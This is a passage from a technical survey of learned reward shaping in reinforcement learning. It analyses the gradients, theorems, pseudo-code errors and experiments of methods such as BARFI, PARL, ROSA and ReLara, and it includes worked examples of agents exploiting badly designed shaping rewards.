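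2. Approximate the inverse by a Neumann series, the matrix version of a geometric series: (−H)⁻¹ ≈ η[I + (I + ηH) + (I + ηH)² + …], cut off after a few terms. It converges if η is small enough and all eigenvalues of H are negative, as they are at a well-defined maximum.
3. Obtain each product of a vector with H by differentiating the dot product of that vector with U, which takes about as much work as an ordinary gradient.

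The computation for an outer update then grows only linearly with the number of parameters. If η is the inner learner's step size, the first term of the series is the one-step meta-gradient, and each further term adds the effect of the reward on one earlier update, as if the policy had already been at the fixed point at that update. In the example with η = 1, one term gives −0.077, six terms give −0.287 and the full series gives −0.393.

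Gupta and colleagues typically set η to 0.0005 and use six terms. Their series then gives an inverse of about 0.003 whether the curvature in some direction of the policy's parameters is 0.1 or 10, although the true inverses are 10 and 0.1. Unless curvatures run into the hundreds, the result is almost proportional to a one-step meta-gradient taken at the policy the inner learner reached. Their printed pseudo-code also applies the series to H instead of −H and drops the minus sign from the gradient formula. The two slips nearly cancel when the series is short and η is small.

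### BARFI's reward, discount and penalty

BARFI, short for behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization, starts from a designer's auxiliary reward f(s, a). The inner learner trains on

r̃(s, a) = b(s, a) + k(s) · r(s, a) + z(s) · f(s, a)

where r is the task reward and the outer level learns b, k and z. BiPaRS learns only a weight on f, whereas this reward has a free term b that can be nonzero where f is zero, and a weight k that can switch off the task reward. Nothing in the formula protects the optimal policies of the task.

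The outer level also learns the discount factor γ̃ that the inner learner uses. It maximizes

J(θ*) − λγ̃

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a reward that ignores f and passes on the task reward could score as well as any other, provided the learner still reached a good policy with it, because the outer score at a fixed point ignores how long learning took. Gupta and colleagues use the discount as a stand-in for speed. A learner with a small γ̃ hardly looks ahead, so it can reach a high true return only if the reward indicates at once which action is good.

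A penalty on sparse rewards would not achieve this, because a reward of −1 in every state except the goal is dense but gives no information about the direction of the goal. If r̃ instead equals the optimal Q-value Q*, a learner with γ̃ = 0 picks the best action in every state.

The penalty may lead the outer level to reduce the true return by up to λ in total to make γ̃ smaller. This hardly matters in cart-pole, where λ was 4 and the best return is 500. In the MountainCar task, λ was 0.25 and the best return is 1, so optimizing the stated objective could sacrifice almost a quarter of the return.

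The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Collect 30 to 150 warm-up episodes and train the policy on r + f, the plain sum.
2. Collect three new episodes with the current policy and use them to estimate ∇J.
3. Estimate A and H from the stored older episodes, and update r̃ and γ̃.
4. Add the new episodes to the store, then make 15 policy updates on stored data, starting from the previous policy.

Fifteen updates may not bring the policy to a fixed point. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on continuity. A small change in the reward should move the fixed point only slightly, so a learner that starts from the previous policy stays close to the fixed point.

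### Correcting the learning algorithm through the reward

Policy-gradient programs usually contain shortcuts that bias their updates. Gupta and colleagues proved in two properties that a suitable r̃ can undo such a bias without changing the learning algorithm.

Property 2 concerns the discount weight γᵗ on the decision at step t, which most programs leave out. The resulting update isn't the gradient of any function, and following it can lead to a worse policy. The proof sets γ̃ = 0 and

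r̃(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) · d_γ(s, a) / d(s, a)

d(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during an episode, and d_γ(s, a) is the same count with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. With γ̃ = 0, the program evaluates each action only by its immediate reward, which already includes future rewards through Q^π. The ratio d_γ(s, a)/d(s, a) restores the missing discount weight. For a state that the agent reaches only at step 50, the ratio is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 when γ is 0.99.

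Property 3 applies the same idea to data from another policy β, such as an older version of the agent. Importance sampling over a whole episode multiplies many probability ratios, and the result can be extremely noisy, so many programs apply only part of the correction. If d counts the visits of β instead of π, the same formula makes a program with no correction produce the fully corrected update on average. The formula requires that β sometimes takes every action that π might take. BARFI's inner learner trains on stored episodes without correction, so it depends on this formula to correct its updates.

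Both results show that such a reward exists, but the outer level still has to find it. The reward contains Q^π, which the agent is trying to learn, and it would have to change whenever the policy does. The implementation restricts the reward further. In the appendix on the three smaller tasks, the free term b(s) depends only on the state. With γ̃ = 0, such a term cannot favour one action over another, so any preference between actions has to come through r and f. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that whether the reward model can represent the required function is a separate question.

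### Experiments with good and bad auxiliary rewards

In cart-pole, Gupta and colleagues first tuned a standard controller that balances the pole. The good auxiliary reward gives the agent 5 when its action matches the controller's and −1 when it does not. The bad one reverses the signs. Under the bad reward, an agent that balances the pole loses 5 on nearly every step and gains 1 from the task, so it gets a higher return by letting the pole fall.

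In MountainCar, a car must swing back and forth to get up a hill, and the task reward is 1 at the top and 0 elsewhere. One auxiliary reward is for pushing in the direction the car is already moving, which is a known solution. The other is for speed, which is only loosely related to success.

| Method | Cart-pole, good | Cart-pole, bad | MountainCar, push | MountainCar, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
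| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adding f directly | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| f as a potential | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI is the only method that does well in all four columns. With good advice it does no better than adding f directly, so its advantage is that it protects against bad advice. The table doesn't include an agent trained on the task reward alone, which is the obvious alternative for a designer who doubts the advice.

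The cart-pole figures for potentials reflect the action-dependent construction described earlier. The speed column is a fairer test, because speed is a property of the state. Its score of 0.00 is expected under Property 1 for an agent that never reaches the top.

In a grid world, reaching the goal in the top right corner gives a reward of 100, and entering the centre gives an auxiliary reward of 50. An agent that keeps stepping in and out of the centre collects 50 on every second step, a discounted total of about 2,500 at γ = 0.99. Agents trained on the unweighted sum of the two rewards looped around the centre and failed the task. BARFI's outer level learned a weight z that turned the centre bonus into a penalty, and its agents reached the goal.

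In another version, f was correct near the goal but wrong near the start, where it rewarded distance from the goal. Over 40 random seeds, the learned weights cancelled the reward near the start. Like the half-wrong advice in Hu and colleagues' tests, this is a case where the weights should depend on the state.

The largest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot rewarded for moving forward and penalized for the torque in its joints. At the usual penalty, all the methods learned. When Gupta and colleagues multiplied the penalty by four, only BARFI and a variant that stores and differentiates through every inner update made progress, over 15 runs each. The policy network had a single layer of 32 units, the discount was fixed, and the outer level adjusted only a constant and the weight on the torque penalty. The test therefore shows that the procedure runs with a small neural network and can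 reduce an excessive penalty, but it does not test learning a full reward at scale.

The practical argument for the implicit gradient is that BARFI's memory use does not grow with the number of inner updates, whereas the variant's does. The experiments do not show that the implicit gradient's direction is better than that of a one-step method, since they include neither LIRPG nor BiPaRS. BARFI also has many settings, including the series length, the warm-up, the number of inner updates and three learning rates. Gupta and colleagues' searches over these settings, together with the final runs, took 15 to 16 years of processor time.

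In the three smaller tasks, the learned discount started at 0.99 and fell during training, as the penalty was designed to make it do. A lower discount is a second way the inner objective can differ from the task objective. For example, a reward of 2 three steps away is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 at γ = 0.99, but only 0.25 at γ = 0.5. A low discount is therefore safe only if the learned reward compensates for the reduced weight on later rewards.

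### The policy decides what the outer level measures

Theorists have studied the same two-level structure under the name bilevel reinforcement learning, mostly for rewards learned from human preferences. The standard procedure there trains a policy on the current reward model, collects human comparisons of the policy's behaviour, refits the reward model to them, and repeats. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *PARL*, point out that the refitting step treats the collected behaviour as fixed data, even though a different reward would have produced a different policy and therefore different behaviour to compare.

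Their outer gradient has two parts. One is the change in the score of given trajectories when the reward parameters change. The other is the change in which trajectories occur:

E[ score(trajectory) · Σₜ ∇_φ log π*(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π* is the optimal policy for the current reward. In reward shaping only the second part exists, because the true return of a given trajectory does not depend on the shaping reward at all. An outer level that ignored this dependence would have no gradient to follow.

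The A-PARL algorithm takes K policy-gradient steps and then uses the implicit gradient with the full Hessian. The printed formula for the Hessian averages the second derivatives of log π along the trajectories but omits a product of first derivatives, which arises because the policy also determines which trajectories occur. In the one-decision example at p = 0.27, without the entropy term, the printed formula gives −0.34 and the correct value is −0.09. BARFI's similar formula is correct for its update, which uses a fixed store of episodes.

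The convergence theorem states that the average squared norm of the outer gradient over T rounds is at most a constant divided by T. It requires that

- the policy and its first two derivatives vary smoothly with θ, and the gradient of log π is bounded;
- the inner objective has a unique optimum and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap to the optimum;
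- the eigenvalues of the Hessian stay away from zero;
- the program can compute all the expectations exactly.

The last condition means that the theorem bounds the number of rounds, not samples, although Chakraborty and colleagues call it a sample-complexity bound. In tests on simulated robots with artificial teachers in place of people, their method reached good performance with up to 63% fewer samples than PEBBLE and SURF, two earlier methods for learning from preferences.

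### An outer gradient from the Bellman equation

The PL and eigenvalue conditions are there to make dθ*/dφ well defined. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, first released in 2024, do without both. They assume finitely many states and actions and an entropy bonus with weight τ at the inner level. The optimal policy is then unique and has a closed form:

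π*(a | s) = exp( [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] / τ )

V*(s) = τ log Σₐ exp( Q*(s, a) / τ )

where Q* and V* include the entropy bonus. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the quantity the outer gradient needs:

∇_φ log π*(a | s) = [∇_φ Q*(s, a) − ∇_φ V*(s)] / τ

V* is the fixed point of an equation that shrinks errors by the factor γ, so its derivative always exists. The matrix in the linear system is I − γP, where P holds the transition probabilities between states under π*, and this matrix always has an inverse. A program need not build it either, because the solution is an expected sum:

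∇_φ Q*(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇_φ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) ], starting with action a in state s

An ordinary value estimator can therefore compute the derivative of Q* if it is given the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. Hu and colleagues' theorem contains the derivative of log π, which their three methods approximate. Under the assumptions of Yang and colleagues, that derivative can be calculated exactly. In the one-decision example, raising z by one unit raises Q* by 2 for B and by 0 for A, and raises V* by 2 × 0.73 = 1.46. So log π*(A) changes at a rate of 0 − 1.46 = −1.46, and multiplying by p = 0.27 gives the earlier result of −0.393.

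When the transition probabilities are available, the method needs a constant number of inner steps per round and a number of outer rounds proportional to 1/ε to bring the average squared outer gradient down to ε. When they are unavailable, the number of rounds is of the same order, but the number of inner steps per round grows with log(1/ε). A version that estimates everything from samples needs on the order of ε^−3.5 samples, up to logarithmic factors. Yang and colleagues believe this is the first sample-complexity result for the problem.

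They list reward shaping as an application but tested the method on learning from preferences, in three Atari games and three MuJoCo tasks with five seeds. It beat the earlier two-level methods in five of the six tasks. It did worse than an agent trained on the true reward in every task except Hopper, though they claim the two perform equally well. In the game BeamRider, its reward model predicted preferences correctly only about 54% of the time, little better than chance. A standard method's reward model was right about 85% of the time, but its agent scored lower.

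### Fewer samples, with neural networks

Two 2026 papers by Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal extend the theory to continuous states and lower the sample requirement. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) keeps the closed-form gradient but allows policies that cannot represent π* exactly. The gradient then has an error proportional to the mismatch between the best available policy and the closed form. A richer policy network removes this error, but more data does not. The method needs on the order of ε^−2 samples. The group's earlier method needed ε^−3, because its approximation to the outer gradient became noisier as it became more accurate. Making ε ten times smaller takes about 3,200 times as many samples at a rate of ε^−3.5, 1,000 times as many at ε^−3 and 100 times as many at ε^−2.

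Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same ε^−2 for an algorithm that updates reward, policy and critic together. They avoid the Hessian by training two policies, one on the inner objective and one on the inner objective plus a small multiple c of the outer objective. In shaping, this gives the second policy a slight extra incentive to do the task. The outer level raises the components of the shaping reward that the second policy collects more of than the first, and lowers those it collects less of.

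In the one-decision example with c = 0.1, the second agent chooses A with probability 0.289 instead of 0.269, so it collects 0.040 less of the bonus for B. Dividing by c gives −0.40, which is close to the exact −0.393 and requires only first derivatives. However, dividing by a small c magnifies random differences between the two agents, which makes the estimate noisy. Gaur and colleagues control this noise by evaluating both policies on the same reweighted trajectories.

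| Work | States | Condition on the inner level | Samples for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | continuous allowed | PL, unique optimum, invertible Hessian | not given |
| Yang and colleagues | finite | entropy bonus | ε^−3.5 |
| Saxena and colleagues | continuous | entropy bonus, policy close to the closed form | ε^−2 |
| Gaur and colleagues | continuous, finite actions | strong pull towards a reference policy | ε^−2 |

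### Assumptions that deep reinforcement learning breaks

The PL condition fails even in tiny tasks. If two actions have rewards 1 and 0, there is no entropy bonus, and the policy picks the better action with probability p, the gradient is p(1 − p) and the gap to the optimum is 1 − p. At p = 0.01 the squared gradient is about 0.0001 while the gap is 0.99, and no fixed positive multiple of the gap stays below the squared gradient for all p. Gaur and colleagues also construct a smooth policy class that gives every action a positive probability and whose values the critic can represent exactly. The class still contains a suboptimal policy where the gradient is zero.

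Their own guarantee replaces the condition with restrictions on the learner. The policy's weights may vary only along a fixed set of directions near their starting values, a penalty holds the policy close to a reference policy, and the critic learns on top of fixed features. The inner solution is the best policy in that neighbourhood, but a shaped agent that starts from random behaviour usually has to move far from that behaviour.

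Neural networks rarely have unique optima or invertible Hessians. In a network with ReLU units, such as BARFI's HalfCheetah policy, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged. The optimal parameters therefore form a continuum, and the Hessian H has zero eigenvalues. A penalty on large weights removes these zero eigenvalues, but an entropy bonus does not, because it depends only on the policy. A program can ignore these flat directions because they do not affect behaviour, but the theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues does not cover this case. It also does not cover the Gaussian policies common in robot control, for which the gradient of log π is unbounded.

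A small outer gradient also does not imply a good policy. In the one-decision example with an entropy weight of 0.1 and z = 1, the squared outer gradient is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The problem therefore counts as solved under a guarantee with ε = 10⁻⁶, even though the agent takes the wrong action more than 99.99% of the time.

The assumption of convergence conflicts most directly with the purpose of shaping. A designer adds reward because the agent learns too slowly, and during that slow period the agent is far from any fixed point. The implicit gradient then describes how a converged policy would respond to a new reward, but the current policy may respond quite differently.

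## A second agent that sets the shaping reward

The gradient methods all need to estimate how the policy would respond to a different shaping reward. Two-agent methods avoid this by having a second reinforcement learner set the shaping reward. This second learner has its own reward and learns by trial and error while the first learns the task. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) calls the second learner the Shaper and the first the Controller. Its method, ROSA (Reinforcement Learning Optimising Shaping Algorithm), uses a shaping reward that cancels over time, so the Shaper should be able to experiment without changing which policy is best.

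### What each agent sees, chooses and maximizes

At every step both agents observe the state. The Controller chooses an action, and the next state depends on this action but not on anything the Shaper does. The Shaper first decides whether to switch shaping on. If it does, it also picks b from a set of integers, and the Controller's shaping reward depends on the values of b at this step and the one before. Shaping then turns off with a fixed probability at each step. Mguni and colleagues tried probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95, so shaping lasts two steps on average at the lowest setting and just over one at the highest.

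The Controller maximizes the discounted sum of the task reward and the shaping reward. The Shaper's objective is a discounted sum of

- the Controller's whole reward, including the shaping reward,
- minus a cost each time the Shaper switches shaping on,
- plus a novelty bonus L(s), which is high in states the Controller has rarely visited and fades with repeated visits.

The cost encourages the Shaper to shape only in states where it matters, so the Shaper has less to learn than the Controller, whose policy must cover every state. For the bonus, Mguni and colleagues mostly use Random Network Distillation (RND), in which one network learns to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the imitation error, which is high in unfamiliar states. Other methods add such a bonus directly to the acting agent's reward, and the agent may then neglect the task to pursue novelty.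 In ROSA, only the Shaper receives the bonus.

### A shaping reward that adds up to zero

Let bₜ be the Shaper's number at step t, with b₋₁ = 0. Leaving the switch aside, the shaping reward is

Fₜ = bₜ − bₜ₋₁/γ

Discounting it by γᵗ gives γᵗbₜ − γᵗ⁻¹bₜ₋₁, so the sum up to step T is

b₀ + (γb₁ − b₀) + (γ²b₂ − γb₁) + … = γᵀb_T

The terms cancel in pairs, as in the 1999 proof, and for bounded numbers the last one again tends to zero.

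This is a rearranged form of potential-based shaping. Multiplying by γ gives γFₜ = γbₜ − bₜ₋₁, which is the shaping reward for the step from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ when b is the potential. The Controller receives this reward one step late, and the division by γ offsets the delay. The first reward, b₀, cancels the −Φ(s₀) that remains in the 1999 proof, so the discounted shaping rewards sum to zero on every path. The Shaper may choose its numbers at random or change its policy during training without changing this sum, because the same bₜ appears in both Fₜ and Fₜ₊₁ and cancels. The numbers therefore behave like the time-indexed potential of Devlin and Kudenko.

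### Closing the account when the switch turns off

The switch complicates the sum. Suppose γ = 0.9, the Shaper switches shaping on at step 1, and the switch turns off at step 4.

| Step | Switch | Number b | Shaping reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | on | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 3 | on | 1.8 | 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.583 |
| 4 | off | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.312 |

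The discounted rewards add up to zero. Without the final reward at step 4, the Controller's discounted total would be 1.31, the discounted value of the last number (0.9³ × 1.8).

The appendix proof includes the closing shaping reward and requires the Shaper's number to be zero whenever the switch turns on or off. However, the formula for the Controller's objective multiplies F by the state of the switch, which is already 0 at step 4, so a program that followed it would leave out the closing reward. If the Controller could go round the shaped stretch every four steps, it would, like the bicycle agent, earn more by circling forever (1.31 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 3.82) than by reaching a goal that gives a reward of 1 once.

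The pseudo-code in the appendix differs from both. At every step with the switch on, it adds a shaping reward of γbₜ₊₁ − bₜ, which is the usual potential-based timing, so the Controller does receive the closing shaping reward. But the pseudo-code never sets the numbers at the two ends of a shaped stretch to zero, and it lists the Shaper's choices as the integers from 1 to m, whereas the main text starts at 0. If the Shaper's number for the state at step 4 were 1.8, the Controller would be left with a net shaping reward of 0.9⁴ × 1.8 = 1.18. In general, the net shaping reward is the discounted number of the state where the switch turned off, minus that of the state where it turned on, and both depend on the Controller's actions. The pseudo-code also draws a new number each time it needs one for a state, so with a random Shaper the shaping rewards cancel only on average.

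An episode that ends while the switch is on causes the same problem. The proof sums over infinitely many steps, but the mazes and Cartpole in ROSA's experiments stop after at most 200. If the example ended at step 3, the Controller would again keep 1.31 unless the program set the last number to zero.

Two settings listed in the appendix also interfere with the cancellation. The shaping reward uses a discount factor of 0.95 while the learner uses 0.99, so the Controller loses an additional 4% of the size of each number. The program also standardizes rewards and clips them to the range −1 to 1. Clipping alone would turn the final reward of −2 in the example into −1 and leave the Controller with 0.66. The theorem does not cover the published program, though it may hold for the idealized game.

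### What the theorems claim

Mguni and colleagues' first proposition has two parts. One is that for every Shaper policy, even an adversarial one, the Controller's optimal policies on the shaped reward are exactly those of the task. This follows from the cancellation when the closing terms and the zeros are in place.

The other part states that the Shaper's own optimal policy maximizes the true return. The proof lets the novelty bonus fade, cancels the shaping reward and treats the total switching cost as a constant, but that cost depends on how often the Shaper switches shaping on. If the Controller's policy is fixed, for example, the Shaper's choices don't affect the states, the task reward or the bonus. They change only the cost, so the Shaper's best policy is never to switch shaping on.

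This matters for the convergence result, which concerns an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent gains by changing only its own policy. The argument above, which Mguni and colleagues do not make, implies that an equilibrium after the bonus has faded consists of an optimal Controller and an idle Shaper. The Controller then trains on the task reward alone, which is good for alignment, but any benefit from the Shaper has to come before the equilibrium.

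The convergence proof covers a variant of Q-learning that stores values in a table or approximates them linearly from fixed features. It assumes, among other things, that the states follow a stationary random process whose long-run averages do not depend on where it starts, and that the Shaper switches only finitely many times. With linear features, the error of the learned values is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the features allow, a factor of about 7 at γ = 0.99. The proof does not cover the experiments, which use PPO with neural networks for all the policies.

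The last claim is that after some finite number of learning rounds, the Controller's true return is at least as high with the Shaper as without it, in every state. The proof infers this from the limits of the two learning curves, which is invalid. If the return after m rounds were 1 − 2/m with the Shaper and 1 − 1/m without it, both would tend to 1, yet the Controller would do worse with the Shaper in every round. The claim does hold if both learners reach an exactly optimal policy in finite time, but only because their returns are then equal. Either way, the result doesn't show that shaping speeds up learning.

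### How the Shaper could learn to help

Like any potential, a Shaper that cannot change the optimal policy can still affect learning through the critic's early errors and through truncated returns. Both apply to ROSA's Controller, which uses λ = 0.95.

It is less clear how the Shaper learns which numbers would help. PPO credits a choice with the rewards that follow it in the same batch of experience. The Controller's policy stays fixed while the program collects a batch, so switching shaping on doesn't change the task rewards in that batch. It can change them only in later batches, after the Controller has updated, and PPO doesn't trace that effect back to the choice. LIRPG and BiPaRS compute this delayed effect with their meta-gradients. In theory, ROSA's Shaper has a reason to avoid the switching cost but no signal about where shaping would help. The novelty bonus doesn't provide that signal,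 because the Shaper collects it whether or not shaping is on.

The timing in the pseudo-code biases the updates towards small values of bₜ. A high bₜ lowers the shaping reward at step t and raises only the shaping reward at step t − 1, which PPO does not credit to the choice of bₜ.

If the shaping rewards do not cancel completely, the Shaper gets a misleading signal. Its objective includes the shaping reward, so it gains whatever the Controller keeps. In the loop without the closing rewards, both agents would gain 1.31 per round, minus the Shaper's switching cost. They could then settle on circling, even though a Shaper that maximized only the true return would have no reason to encourage it.

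### Mazes, Cartpole and video games

Mguni and colleagues first tested ROSA in three mazes. In the first, an easily reached goal gives a reward of 0.5 and a less accessible one gives 1. The Controller visited the easier goal more and more often early in training, then shifted toward the better one. A heat map shows shaping rewards along the path to the better goal. The second maze has two rooms joined by a gateway, with a penalty of 0.01 for every step and a reward of 1 at the goal. ROSA solved this maze, while the other methods failed, and its shaping rewards were concentrated around the gateway. In the third, a large part of the maze contains nothing of value. RND, which rewards the acting agent for novelty, drew the agent into the empty part, but ROSA's Shaper learned to ignore it.

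The heat maps are hard to reconcile with Mguni and colleagues' statement that the Shaper had only one number to choose from in their experiments, so it could decide only where to switch shaping on. If that number is c, the pseudo-code gives a shaping reward of 0.95c − c = −0.05c at every step where shaping is on, the same small penalty everywhere. The main-text formula, with zeros at the ends, would instead add c shortly after shaping switches on and subtract c/γ when it switches off. Only the main-text formula could make a gateway attractive to approach.

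The larger tests were the sparse-reward version of Cartpole, the Atari games Gravitar and Solaris, and Super Mario, in which the agent can go hundreds of steps without a reward. The baselines were PPO, RND, ICM (another curiosity method) and LIRPG. BiPaRS was a baseline only in Cartpole, because no other task had a hand-written shaping reward for it to weight. ROSA clearly beat the best baseline in Cartpole and Gravitar and matched it in Solaris and Super Mario. In Solaris, RND and ICM started well but then got much worse, while ROSA's performance held up.

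In further tests Mguni and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Shaping in every state, no switch | about 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5 in a maze |
| Simple visit counts in place of RND | slower than with RND |
| No novelty bonus | still better than plain PPO |
| TRPO in place of PPO for the Controller | kept improving where plain TRPO got stuck |

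The third result is the most informative. Without the bonus, the idealized Shaper gains nothing by switching shaping on, and if it never did so, the method would reduce to plain PPO. The improvement must come from something outside the theory, such as the random choices of an untrained Shaper or shaping rewards that fail to cancel. The second result also shows that the strength of the bonus matters in practice, though the reason is not clear from the printed objective.

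The switching cost needs careful tuning. In a 25 × 25 grid, performance was good only with a cost between about 0.01 and 0.1 per switch, although the theory sets the cost at 1. If the cost is too low, the Shaper adds shaping rewards indiscriminately, and if it is too high, the Shaper withholds useful ones. Mguni and colleagues leave the choice of cost to future work and recommend tuning it for each environment. They also tuned the weights of the two kinds of reward, the probability that the switch turns off, and the output size of the RND network. The values they list give 480 combinations, not counting the switching cost. A designer who uses ROSA to avoid writing a shaping reward by hand therefore still has to tune these settings.

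Mguni and colleagues also tested whether the Shaper adapts to the Controller. In a corridor with a good and a poor goal at equal distances, they gave the Controller an artificially random policy that often drifted towards the poor goal. The Shaper gave high rewards at and beneath the starting point, which counteracted the drift. It used less shaping with the ordinary Controller.

### A Shaper with a free-form reward

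ReLara, the method in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* (Ma, Sima and colleagues, 2024), keeps the two agents but drops the cancelling form. The Shaper takes the state and the Controller's chosen action as input and outputs a shaping reward F within a fixed range. The Controller trains on r + βF, with β set to 0.2 by default. The Shaper's reward is the task reward alone, and the method has no switch, switching cost or novelty bonus. Ma and colleagues contrast this cooperation with ROSA, which they mistakenly describe as a zero-sum game between competitors, although ROSA's Shaper shares the Controller's reward.

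ReLara does not guarantee policy invariance, because the Controller maximizes r + βF and nothing in the method makes this sum rank policies as r does. Ma and colleagues argue that the learned policy stays consistent with the task because the Shaper introduces no additional objective, but the Shaper's reward could still change which policy is best for the Controller. Suppose the Shaper gave a reward of 1 at every step in some state far from the goal. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, staying there forever would be worth 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 to the Controller, compared with 1 for reaching a goal that gives a single reward of 1. The Controller would return to the task only if the Shaper learned to stop giving this reward.

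Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of convergence either. They expect the two agents to converge if each agent's algorithm does. But the guarantees for those algorithms assume a fixed environment, and here each agent keeps changing the other's environment.

To explain how the Shaper can learn which rewards help, they treat the Controller's network weights as a hidden part of the Shaper's environment. A shaping reward changes the weights, which changes later actions and so the task rewards the Shaper collects. The meta-gradient of LIRPG follows the same chain, but the printed algorithm breaks it. It stores each shaping reward for training the Shaper, then draws a new one from the latest Shaper when it updates the Controller. The stored reward never reaches the Controller, so it can't have caused the task rewards that follow it in the data. For a given state and action,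 the Shaper's choice of reward therefore makes no difference to what happens next. Any difference in value that its critic learns between rewards must come from approximation errors or from the mixture of old and new experience in the store.

### Results of the free-form Shaper

ReLara still did well in experiments on ten tasks, each of which gives a reward of 1 when the agent meets a target and 0 otherwise. The tasks include making a four-legged robot walk a set distance (AntFar) or a longer one (AntVeryFar), keeping a two-legged robot upright (WalkerKeep), and having a robot arm touch a random point (RobotReach) or push a cube to a target (RobotPush). The table shows the average return per episode over all of training for six of the tasks.

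| Task | ReLara | ROSA | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntFar | 67.8 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 6.3 |
| AntVeryFar | 64.1 | 0.6 | 20.7 | 1.8 |
| WalkerKeep | 77.1 | 32.1 | 71.0 | 33.8 |
| RobotReach | 103.6 | 0.3 | 45.0 | 110.4 |
| RobotPush | 58.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| MountainCar | 0.89 | −0.90 | −0.05 | 0.93 |

ReLara's Controller learns with SAC, so comparing ReLara with the SAC column is the best way to measure what the Shaper adds. ReLara's gain over SAC is large on every task in the table except WalkerKeep. In MountainCar and RobotReach, PPO without shaping did slightly better than ReLara, which Ma and colleagues attribute to ReLara's initial phase of random actions.

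ROSA did worse than plain PPO in six of the ten tasks, although Mguni and colleagues prove in their last theorem that the Shaper never leaves the Controller worse off in the long run. The ROSA and PPO programs may differ in more than the Shaper, and ROSA is at a disadvantage when someone else runs it because it is sensitive to its switching cost. Still, the comparison shows that the theorem gives little protection in practice.

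Ma and colleagues suggest that ReLara benefits from the Shaper even before it is well trained, because its random early rewards push the Controller's policy in many directions and make a first success more likely. When they plotted the rewards in MountainCar over the car's position, the rewards were uniformly random at first and higher near the flag by step 100,000. In all ten tasks, using the Shaper only in the first half of training gave better results than using it only in the second half, as the exploration explanation predicts. Using it throughout training beat both. Their tests do not include a Shaper that never learns and only adds random rewards, which would show how much of the gain comes from exploration.

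The half-and-half test also bears on whether the shaping reward is aligned with the task. A Controller whose Shaper is removed halfway through training learns from the task reward alone after that, so any distortion of the objective ends there. If the free-form reward had led the policy away from the task, removing it should have raised the return. The return was lower without it in every task, so the test gives no sign of such a distortion. However, the returns are averaged over all of training, so they would not show a small gap between the final policy and the optimal one.

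The weight β has no theoretical justification. Ma and colleagues report that ReLara is generally robust to it, but their results on the hardest tasks contradict this. In RobotPush the average return was 58.7 at β = 0.2 but 0.3 at 0.1 and 5.6 at 0.3. In AntVeryFar it fell from 64.1 at 0.2 to 5.4 at 0.1 and 1.5 at 0.4. They also tried a Shaper that sees only the state. It did about as well as the original in several tasks but scored 2.2 in RobotPush and 48.4 in RobotReach, where the quality of a reward depends most on the action. Ma and colleagues expect a second agent to be redundant or harmful in tasks whose reward is frequent and informative.

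### Successors in several tasks and with a teacher

*Centralized Reward Agent for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) extends ReLara to several tasks at once. Its method, CenRA, gives each task its own Controller and trains a single Shaper on the pooled experience of all of them. The Shaper trains more on tasks that differ from the rest and on those where the Controller lags behind. Once trained, it can shape the reward of a new task, as the learned potentials of Zou and colleagues do. On sparse-reward tasks with discrete and continuous actions, including the robot-arm benchmark Meta-World, CenRA learned faster than several multi-task baselines and transferred to tasks it had not trained on.

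CenRA's shaping reward is again free-form. It is λF, with λ between 0 and 1, and CenRA's equations contain no potential. The transferred reward can therefore change the optimal policy of the new task, whereas a transferred potential cannot. The Shaper also takes only a state and an action as input, so if two tasks share a state but have different goals, it gives the same rewards in both unless the state itself describes the task. A fitted potential has the same problem in the corridor with an exit at each end.

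The printed training rule for CenRA's Shaper multiplies ∇ log π(F | s, a) by an error that measures whether the task went better than expected. The error does not depend on F, so the update averages to zero over the Shaper's own draws, by the same identity that removes a potential from REINFORCE. Using stored rewards instead of fresh draws would not teach the Shaper which rewards help, since the error is the same for all of them. The reported gains show that the Shaper's rewards are useful, but the equations do not explain how it learns them.

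The ReLara group has also moved away from the second agent. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes ReLara's separate agent as a black box that needs more iterations to converge. It replaces the agent with a statistical estimate, which Bahrpeyma describes as a success rate with a Beta distribution to express its uncertainty. The shaping rewards start random and become more precise as experience accumulates, much like ReLara's. ReLara still performed better in RobotReach, where the target moves in every episode and the Shaper benefits from seeing the action. Bahrpeyma finds only empirical evidence that the simpler method is stable, and no theorem on optimal policies.

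Reward Training Wheels (Wang et al., 2025) gives the second agent a smaller role. The designer writes several auxiliary rewards, and the second agent, called the teacher, adjusts their weights to suit the current ability of the student, which is the Controller. The teacher chooses the weights based on the student's task performance, as the outer level of BiPaRS does. Bahrpeyma places the two methods in the same class, which has no proof of invariance.

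## Keeping the potential-based form while the shaper is being learned

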